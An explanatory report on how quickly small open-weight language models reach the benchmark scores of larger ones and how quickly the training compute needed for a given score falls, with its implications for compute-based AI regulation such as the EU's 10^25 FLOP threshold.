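# How small open-weight language models catch up with larger ones, and what this means for rules based on training compute

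## What is a small open-weight model, and what does a compute threshold measure?

A language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. A small open-weight model is one with up to about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that anyone can download and run on one consumer machine. A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Developers whose models exceed it take on extra duties, such as assessing the risks those models pose. The European Union's AI Act sets its best-known threshold at 10^25 operations. Small models now reach test scores that once took models many times their size, and most are trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. It is therefore unclear whether such a threshold still separates the models that worried legislators from the rest.

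### How developers make a language model

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large number of numeric values, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. During training, the developer's software feeds the model text, compares the model's guess about the next piece with the actual one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess.

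The pieces are called tokens, and each is a whole word or a fragment of one. The 16.2 billion words of web text prepared for training in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

Most training compute goes into pre-training, the first pass over a very large text collection. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3, its 2025 family of open-weight models, in three stages. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), each model trained first on more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion with a larger share of science, code and reasoning, and finally on hundreds of billions from long documents.

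In post-training, the next stage, the Qwen team trained its larger models on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. For the smaller models, the team relied on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a larger one.

A model's weights are more or less its parameters, and an open-weight release lets outsiders download them. The release need not include the training data or the code, so outsiders can run and modify the model without being able to rebuild it. Campus Technology's *Meta Releases Muse Glimmer, an Open-Weight AI Model* (2026) distinguishes open-weight from fully open-source systems in this way. Muse Glimmer is a recent small model, with 30 billion parameters according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer and presses Washington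 on open-weight AI*.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A common one, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, so the term covers different models each year.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D are enough to estimate training compute well.

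Take one token. In the forward pass, where the model computes its guess, each parameter multiplies one number and the product joins a running sum. That makes one multiplication and one addition, so N parameters cost about 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so as to reduce the error. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, explains why this costs twice as much. The computer has to calculate one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the intermediate values passing between layers, and each set takes about as much work as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4N, and the total over all tokens is

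C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, and it accounts for a larger share of the total in narrow models than in wide ones. For most training runs, leaving it out changes the estimate little. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

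The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives a figure of 36 trillion training tokens for all the models in the family. For the model with 4 billion parameters, training compute is therefore six times 4 billion times 36 trillion, or about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of 10^25. To reach 10^25, the same model would need about 417 trillion tokens, more than eleven times what it got. A model with 30 billion parameters, all of them used for every token, would need only about 56 trillion. The upper end of the small range is therefore fairly close to the European threshold, while models of a few billion parameters are far below it.

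These calculations cover only pre-training. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model first has to generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token, another through a reference copy of the model, and the usual six operations per parameter for learning, for a total of about 10N operations per token. At that rate, increasing the 4-billion-parameter model's total compute by a tenth would take about 2 trillion generated tokens. Even if post-training doubled the total, the model would still be below a fifth of the threshold.

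The formula needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, a common design. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, while a mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. Only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active for any one token. Idle experts do no arithmetic, so Erben and colleagues count only active parameters as N. This gives about 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than for the dense 4-billion-parameter model. Using all 30.5 billion parameters would overstate the compute about ninefold.

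### Memory decides who can run a model

To run a model, a computer has to keep its parameters in fast memory. How much memory they take depends on the number of bits used to store each one. At 16 bits, or two bytes, 30 billion parameters take 60 GB. At 4 bits they take 15 GB. Storing parameters with fewer bits is called quantisation, and it reduces accuracy somewhat. High-end consumer graphics cards have roughly 24 to 32 GB of memory, so a 30-billion-parameter model fits on one at 4 bits but not at 16. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would take 350 GB at 16 bits and still almost 90 GB at 4.

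Actual requirements are higher, since the computer also stores intermediate results for the text it is working on. The University of Virginia's *GPU Memory Requirements* lists 17.6 GB for a 27-billion-parameter Google model at 4 bits with a text of about 4,000 tokens, compared with 13.5 GB for the parameters alone. With 128,000 tokens, the requirement rises to 61 GB. The claim that small models run on consumer machines is true enough for texts of moderate length. Campus Technology reported that Meta shrank Muse Glimmer's language model to less than 20 GB, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a laptop.

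A mixture-of-experts design does not reduce this burden. All the experts have to stay loaded because the next token may need any of them. The technical primer *Gemma 4* makes this point about a Google model with 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active. The table shows both calculations for the two Qwen3 models and a hypothetical dense model with 30 billion parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute on 36 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Memory for parameters at 4 bits |
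|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 417 trillion | 2 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 505 trillion | 15 GB |
| Dense 30-billion model | 30 billion | 30 billion | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 56 trillion | 15 GB |

The last two models need the same amount of memory, but one took nine times as much compute to train as the other. Someone deciding whether to download one of them cares about how many gigabytes it needs, while a regulator applying a compute threshold looks only at the FLOP the developer used once, to train the model before release.

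### Why regulators chose training compute

Parameter count would have been a simpler measure, but it ignores how long a model trained. Two examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) illustrate this, although the Commission uses them for another purpose. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while a model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes more, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission argues that compute combines model size and data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, so a law needs one threshold instead of two.

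A developer can also make that estimate before training starts, because large training runs are expensive and companies plan N and D in advance. But a benchmark score can be measured only once there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler also point out that a developer might be able to adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark to escape regulation without changing its abilities much.

After training, compute can also be calculated from hardware records, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed in operations per second, and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Assuming the chips ran at half their top speed, it calculates about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would have taken about three weeks to train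 on a thousand of these chips. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when the thresholds in use are factors of ten apart. Another advantage of hardware records is that a cloud company could confirm them without seeing the developer's data or design.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing cost of a run was about 7 million dollars for 10^25 operations in 2024, and about 70 million for 10^26. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and small firms.

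The evidence that training compute is connected with what models can do starts with scaling laws, which are regular relations between the resources used in training and the error that remains afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent. The pattern was very steady, and some of the trends in the study span more than seven orders of magnitude.

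The step from loss to ability is less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The step from ability to harm depends on many things besides the model, including who wants to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, accept all this and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They think a threshold should be an initial filter that picks out models for closer study, and that tests of each model should then determine which precautions it needs.

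Heim and Koessler argue that a developer cannot evade a threshold by cutting compute, because the model would get worse. They specify that this holds for a given architecture and training algorithm. Small models, however, have improved largely because developers changed the methods and the data. Heim and Koessler regard such gains as natural progress rather than evasion, which seems a fair description of developers' motives. Still, regulators are left with a fixed threshold that now corresponds to a more capable model than it did when the law passed.

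### Fewer parameters, less compute, or a smaller gap

"Small models are catching up" can refer to three different developments, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A model can match an older one with fewer parameters without using less training compute. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* rates the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, before post-training, as comparable to its 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 predecessor. But the number of training tokens rose from about 18 trillion to 36 trillion between the two generations. By the formula, the older model took roughly 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the newer one 8.6 × 10^23. The newer model therefore counts as slightly larger under a compute threshold, even though it fits on a smaller machine.

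Training compute can also fall without reducing the memory needed to run a model. The Qwen team found that its mixture-of-experts models performed about as well as its dense models when trained on the same data, while using a fifth as many active parameters, which implies about a fifth of the training compute. The user still needs enough memory to hold every expert.

Small models can keep catching up with older models without closing the gap to the frontier, because the frontier also moves. Suppose that each year the best small model reaches the score that the best model of any size had reached twelve months before. The lag, meaning the time between the first model to reach a score and the first small model to do so, would then stay at twelve months. That would be somewhat reassuring to a regulator concerned with the most capable models of the day, but not to one concerned with a particular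 dangerous ability. A year after that ability first appeared in a frontier model, people could be running a small model with the same ability at home.

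## How quickly do small models reach the scores of larger ones?

The best models that fit on one gaming graphics card have tended to reach the benchmark scores of frontier models six to twelve months later. The number of parameters needed to reach a fixed score has fallen by roughly a factor of ten per year. The studies behind these figures have real weaknesses, and their data end in 2025. Measurements from 2026 suggest a similar pace for models with about 30 billion parameters, while models with a few billion reach the same scores some months later.

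### A fixed score with fewer parameters

The best-known comparison comes from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) reported that the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU in 2022 had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters had passed the same mark, a 142-fold reduction in about two years. If the decline was steady, the necessary size halved about every three and a half months.

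Because this trend has only two points, overlooking one model changes its rate a great deal. DeepMind announced in March 2022 that its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, had scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, so 540 billion looks too high as a starting point. From 70 billion, the fall is about eighteenfold and the halving time is nearly six months, which is still fast.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) uses a much larger sample. Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, downloaded the results of more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, which cover following instructions, mathematics, science questions and several kinds of reasoning. Puri then set a target average, such as 35 percent, found every model that had beaten it by a given date, and recorded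 the 25th percentile of their sizes, the size that about a quarter of those models fall below. For the 35 percent target, this size fell about tenfold in a year, which again means halving roughly every three and a half months. Puri found declines at all five targets, from 30 to 50 percent, and similar declines on each benchmark separately.

Using the 25th percentile keeps one odd result from determining the curve, but it also makes the curve depend on which models people upload. Suppose the smallest model scoring above 35 percent has 7 billion parameters and remains the smallest all year. If hobbyists upload a few hundred modified copies of it, the 25th percentile drops to 7 billion even though nobody has built a better small model. This could account for some of the tenfold fall.

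The data are also older than the paper. Puri describes the fall as happening over the past year, but the leaderboard ended in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, so that year is mostly 2024. The highest average on the leaderboard was 52 percent. Meta's Llama models of all sizes had by then roughly converged at about 45 percent, so the larger ones had lost much of their advantage on these six tests. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to such tests.

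### The densing law

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, estimated how large a model built with a fixed recipe would have to be to match each model's score. They then divided that size by the original model's actual size.

They began by training a series of very small models, with 5 million to about 830 million parameters, on one text collection. They varied the amount of text from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. On each benchmark, they measured the models' loss on worked answers to the questions. To these results they fitted a formula in which the loss L falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow:

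L = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

The data determine the four constants a, b, α and β.

Most models this small do no better than random guessing on the benchmarks, so their results can't be used to relate loss to scores. For the second step, the researchers therefore measured the loss and scores of larger, well-trained open models and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve stays near the random-guessing score at high loss and levels off near the maximum score at low loss.

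The third step runs the calculation backwards. Given a model's score, the S-shaped curve yields a loss, and the first formula then yields the N that would produce this loss, with D fixed at one trillion tokens. Xiao and colleagues call this N the effective parameter size. Their measure of quality, which they call capability density, is

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter model trained with the fixed recipe has a density of 3.

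Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models, all without post-training, on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density reached by each date grew exponentially:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

The slope A was about 0.007 per day. Density doubles when A × t grows by ln 2, or 0.693, which takes about 99 days, or 3.3 months. At that rate, the size needed for a fixed score falls about twelvefold in a year, close to Puri's figure. One of their examples is MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 that did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from September 2023. It had 35 percent of the parameters after four months, where the trend would predict about 41 percent. (ModelBest itself develops MiniCPM.)

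The researchers note that the growth rate depends on which benchmarks and fixed recipe are used. They also estimate that density grew 50 percent faster after the release of ChatGPT than before.

The calculation assumes one trillion training tokens, so developers can raise a model's density by training it on more text. A doubling of density therefore does not mean that they needed half as many training operations.

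The calculation also becomes unstable for very good models. With D fixed, the loss in the first formula cannot fall below b × D^(−β), no matter how many parameters the model has. If a model's score implies a loss just above this floor, its effective size is very large, and a slightly better score can double that size. Some of the measured growth may come from models getting close to this floor.

The three estimates agree surprisingly well on a halving time of around three and a half months, but I would not treat that figure as precise. The AI Index estimate no longer matches the others if Chinchilla is the starting point, and the other two studies cover much the same open-weight models from the same period.

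### Months behind the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how many months the best open-weight models that fit on one high-end gaming card lag behind the best models of any kind. The card was first Nvidia's RTX 4090 and later the RTX 5090, which cost less than 2,500 dollars. Epoch AI assumed that users store the parameters at about 4 bits each and work with texts of about 8,000 tokens. The older card then holds a model of about 27 billion parameters and the newer one a model of about 40 billion, somewhat above the usual limit for a small model.

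Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the best small models' scores by release date and another to the frontier models' scores, then calculated the average time lag between them. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On a composite index of several benchmarks it was 6.3 months. The composite includes the other two tests, so the three results are not independent.

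The fourth measure was LM Arena, a website where users vote on which of two answers they prefer, and the lag there was 12.4 months. The November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had a rating of 1,314, and the first small model in the data to pass it was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, 16 months later. The lag was shorter for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, whose rating a small Qwen3 model passed nine months later, in July 2025.

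The table gives some pairs from Epoch AI's data on GPQA Diamond.

| Frontier model | Score | Small model | Parameters | Score | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 31 | Phi-3 Medium (April 2024) | 14 billion | 33 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 54 | Phi-4 (December 2024) | 15 billion | 57.5 | 6 |
| o1-mini, high effort (September 2024) | 62 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (January 2025) | 33 billion | 62 | 4 |
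| o1 (December 2024) | 75 | EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 32 billion | 74 | 7 |

The last row compares OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, with LG's EXAONE 4.0, which scored within a point of it while running on a gaming graphics card. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would make it almost 130 times as large as Phi-3 Medium.

Some of this catch-up is due to a newer graphics card. The size limit rose by almost half when the RTX 5090 came out, and EXAONE 4.0 would have been too large for the older card under Epoch AI's assumptions. Without the new card, the lag at the end of the period would have been longer. The scores come from different testers, and where no independent score existed, Epoch AI used the developers' own, which tend to be slightly higher. Epoch AI expects the lag in everyday use to be somewhat longer than the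 benchmarks suggest, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise for particular tests.

### Small models in 2026

The newest independent scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains how the company runs all models under the same conditions and combines several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. The company sometimes replaces the tests with harder ones, so scores are comparable only within the same version of the index. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored 39 in April 2026 and 30 in August, although the model had not changed.

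Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compared two small models with GPT-5, which users can set to reason for a shorter or longer time. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the same as GPT-5 at medium effort. Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at low effort. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5*, so the small models matched it at most eight months later. The lag behind the first model to reach these scores could be longer, because another model may have reached them before GPT-5. Although their average scores were equal, Qwen3.5 27B was ahead of GPT-5 at medium effort on tasks that require many steps with tools, and far behind it on factual knowledge.

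Qwen3.5 27B scored 86 on GPQA Diamond. The last model in Epoch AI's table for that benchmark, EXAONE 4.0, scored 74. The first frontier model in Epoch AI's data to reach 85 was a June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at most ten months before Qwen3.5 27B. This lag is in line with those before August 2025, though perhaps a little longer.

Progress at a constant size is easier to see within one model family. Google's Gemma 3, from March 2025, did not reason before answering and scored 10 on the April 2026 version of the index. Gemma 4 31B scored 32 with reasoning switched off and 39 with it on. Most of the improvement in those 13 months therefore did not depend on reasoning before answering.

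The lag appears longer on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives a score of 144 for a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, released in February 2026. Among earlier frontier models, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, so the small model was about 11 to 14 months behind. The margins of error are a few points wide, which means a few months either way at the frontier's pace of 14 points per year. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models of any size have been only about four months behind the frontier on the same index since January 2026.

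Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that Meta released in August 2026, scored 35 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) puts it about level with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, which scored 36. But Kimi K2.5 did better on a test of realistic office work.

The other was Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, with a score of 52. According to Willison (2026), this equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Two months earlier, the best open-weight models of any size had scored 44 on a slightly different version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The flagship models closest to Qwen3.8 27B in that June ranking were GPT-5.5 at 55 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56, so it had not quite caught up with either. Luna was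 only about a month old, but OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in the July figures from Artificial Analysis (2026).

In late October, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index, which has much harder tasks, including office projects with thousands of source files and changes to real software projects. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on this version and Muse Glimmer scores 6, according to the company's pages *Qwen3.8 27B* and *Muse Glimmer*. Muse Glimmer had two thirds of Qwen3.8 27B's score on the August version, but has less than a third on the new one. Two models can score close together on one set of tasks and far apart on a harder one, which is a reason to be careful with every lag in this section. The company lists no version 5 score for GPT-5, so it is not yet possible to say which frontier model of 2025 would score 20.

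A model's size is also a poor predictor of how long users wait for an answer. On commercial servers, Qwen3.8 27B took almost 29 minutes per task on version 5, nearly twice the median for comparable models. With reasoning switched off, it took 13 minutes and its score fell from 20 to 10.

Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November, also scored 20. It has 26 billion parameters in total, about as many as Qwen3.8 27B, but uses 5.4 billion of them for each token. On this index, developers took about three months to reach the same score with a fifth of the active parameters.

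The Intelligence Index is less useful for the smallest models, since many of them would score close to zero on version 5. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. This method estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so it can place models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests. The table combines scores from the company's *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* for December 2026 and its *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* for November. The Qwen3.8 27B score is from 20 November and comes from the company's *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*.

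| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 27 billion | 303 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 26 billion | 5.4 billion | 300 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | 30 billion | 268 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | OpenBMB | 15 billion | 2.8 billion | 264 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 7 billion | 7 billion | 256 |
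| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 30.7 billion | 30.7 billion | 253 |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 3.7 billion | 3.7 billion | 242 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | OpenBMB | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion | 221 |
| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 216 |

Differences of a few points mean little here, since the estimate for K2 Horizon 7B moved from 263 to 256 between 20 November and December. But the table shows that size and score are now only loosely connected within this class. For example, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scores about the same as Muse Glimmer and needs half the memory.

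### Models under 10 billion parameters

In 2025, models of this size could match an older frontier model on one test and be far behind it on another. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60 on GPQA Diamond and 77 on MMLU-Pro. In Epoch AI's data, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model further trained by the Chinese company DeepSeek had similar scores on both in May 2025, with 61 and 74. In August, ten months after the Claude version, Tencent's 4-billion-parameter Hunyuan-4B also scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, but only 52 on MMLU-Pro.

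By March 2026, small models were doing well at questions about images. On MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of visual reasoning, Qwen3.5 4B scored 65 percent, Qwen3.5 9B scored 69 percent, and the 27-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 75 percent, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The 4B model came within 10 points of a model about seven times its size.

K2 Horizon 7B is the clearest case of catch-up so far. It matches Gemma 4 31B on the Progress Index with less than a quarter of the parameters, and it reached that score no more than about seven and a half months after Gemma 4 came out. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months, the same as in the older studies. However, this estimate is based on a single pair of models, and Gemma 4 31B was not the most efficient model of its time, since Qwen3.5 27B was smaller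 and scored higher.

Gemma 4 31B had matched GPT-5 at low effort. If the two indexes rank models similarly, a 7-billion-parameter model reached that level about 15 months after GPT-5's release, while a 31-billion-parameter model took eight months. At 4 bits each, the smaller model's parameters take up 3.5 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop without a gaming graphics card.

Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters still score well below larger ones. K2 Horizon 3.7B is 11 points behind Gemma 4 31B. MiniCPM5-2B and LFM3-1.7B are more than 30 points behind it, roughly the gap between Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8 27B.

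## How fast does the training compute needed for a given score fall?

The training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score has probably fallen roughly tenfold per year since 2023. Published estimates range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold per year, mostly because researchers measured different things. A compute threshold depends on this rate, not on how quickly parameter counts fall.

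Two of Alibaba's models show how large the savings can be. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, an eleventh as much. The two models were about equally good before post-training, and the newer one was clearly better after it. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given score would fall more than fortyfold per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It generated about 60 million tokens on the tests in the Intelligence Index, seven times as many as the older model, so some of the compute moved from training to use.

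### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Researchers use the term algorithmic efficiency for two different quantities. Catch-up efficiency describes how the least compute any model has used to reach a given score falls after the first model reaches it. Frontier efficiency is the improvement in the most capable models of the day that comes from better methods and data, compared with what the same compute would have achieved with older ones.

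Efficiency gains at the frontier are hard to observe because nobody has trained a 2012-style model with 2025 levels of compute. Researchers either train small models with old and new methods and extrapolate, or fit a statistical model to past results. They often express their estimates as effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date.

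Catch-up may be faster because later developers know that a score is attainable and can train on text that stronger models generated. But some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which favours frontier developers. A regulator needs the catch-up rate to estimate when developers could reproduce a dangerous ability using less training compute than a threshold.

### Predicting text and passing tests

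Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the usual baseline, a threefold fall per year. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They began with a formula for the loss L much like the one behind the densing law, and let the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D gain value over time:

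N_eff = N × e^(g × t)

D_eff = D × e^(h × t)

L = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D_eff^(−β)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods make parameters and data go further. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. In the fitted formula it doubles every 8.4 months, so the compute needed for the same loss halves every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall per year, usually rounded to three. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a fall of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year.

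The estimate covers only pre-training and cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. It also assumes that all developers use equally good methods at any given date. The developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, in which case the estimate can attribute the effect of one to the other. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho treats this as a serious objection and notes that the true rate could be several times slower.

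Rates estimated from test scores are much higher. An online analysis from late 2025, which Epoch AI includes in its list of estimates, combined training compute figures with scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each multiple of five points on the index, the analyst fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold per year. An average that gave more weight to scores with better data was 57-fold. After allowing for other evidence, the analyst guessed 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

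One reason for the difference is that a model can get much better at tests without getting better at predicting ordinary text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Qwen3 with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Qwen3 trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Millidge expects Llama 2 to still be far better at predicting obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers. Choosing data to raise test scores lowers the compute needed for a given score, but does much less to reduce the loss on web text.

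Reasoning also raises the rates based on test scores. Epoch AI lists an estimate that reasoning improved the first reasoning models' scores on science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times the training compute would have. Spread over two years, this one-time gain contributes a factor of about three per year, so a rate of 16-fold per year would be only about fivefold without it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a similar number by another route. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

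capability = k × ln(C) + b

where C is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the sizes within each generation shared a training recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

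The result depends heavily on k. The training compute needed for a given score falls fourfold per year with the value from Llama 2, and about twentyfold with the value from Llama 3.1. When statistical error is also included, the estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall per year. The researchers also excluded models they knew to be distilled, although distillation is one of the main ways of making a good small model.

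### A few models can change the rate

The online analysis gives yearly rates for individual scores that range from twofold to 30,000-fold, which is an obvious weakness. The highest rate is for a score of 45 points, which xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a similar score and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used much less compute. The rate is so high because the two companies already differed in efficiency, not because training methods improved that much in a week.

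A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. When the analyst repeated the calculation without them, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still considered the method unreliable, because choices that should hardly matter changed the answer so much. The analyst replied that even the low results were mostly above threefold per year, and the commenter agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

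Missing data can also make the measured fall too large or too small. GPT-4 counts as the first model to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, although OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 8. No compute estimate exists for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the line for 5 points starts with the much larger GPT-4 and probably falls too steeply. If an unlisted model used more compute to reach a score before the first listed one, the true fall was larger than the measured one.

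The commenter also pointed out that newer models are more likely to have trained on test questions or similar material. The analyst accepted this, but they disagreed about reasoning. The commenter argued that a developer who saves on training but needs far more inference compute has not really made the ability cheaper. The analyst thought this mattered little for misuse, citing a study in which a language model produced working software exploits for about 24 dollars each. The dispute matters less for a threshold based only on training compute, because work that moves from training to use no longer counts towards the threshold, whatever it costs the user.

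DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored about 66. The commenter predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenth as much. The commenter's 80 percent interval ran from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. The analyst's central forecast was lower, at 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

An exact check of the forecast is impossible because Artificial Analysis has since replaced the tests in the index, and a 2025 score of 65 has no fixed equivalent on later versions. The Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, released in February 2026, offers a rough check. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, training took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a sixth of DeepSeek's figure after only five months, and inside the commenter's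 interval. But both the token count and the model's ability to score 65 on the old tests are assumptions.

### Old scores get cheaper while records get more expensive

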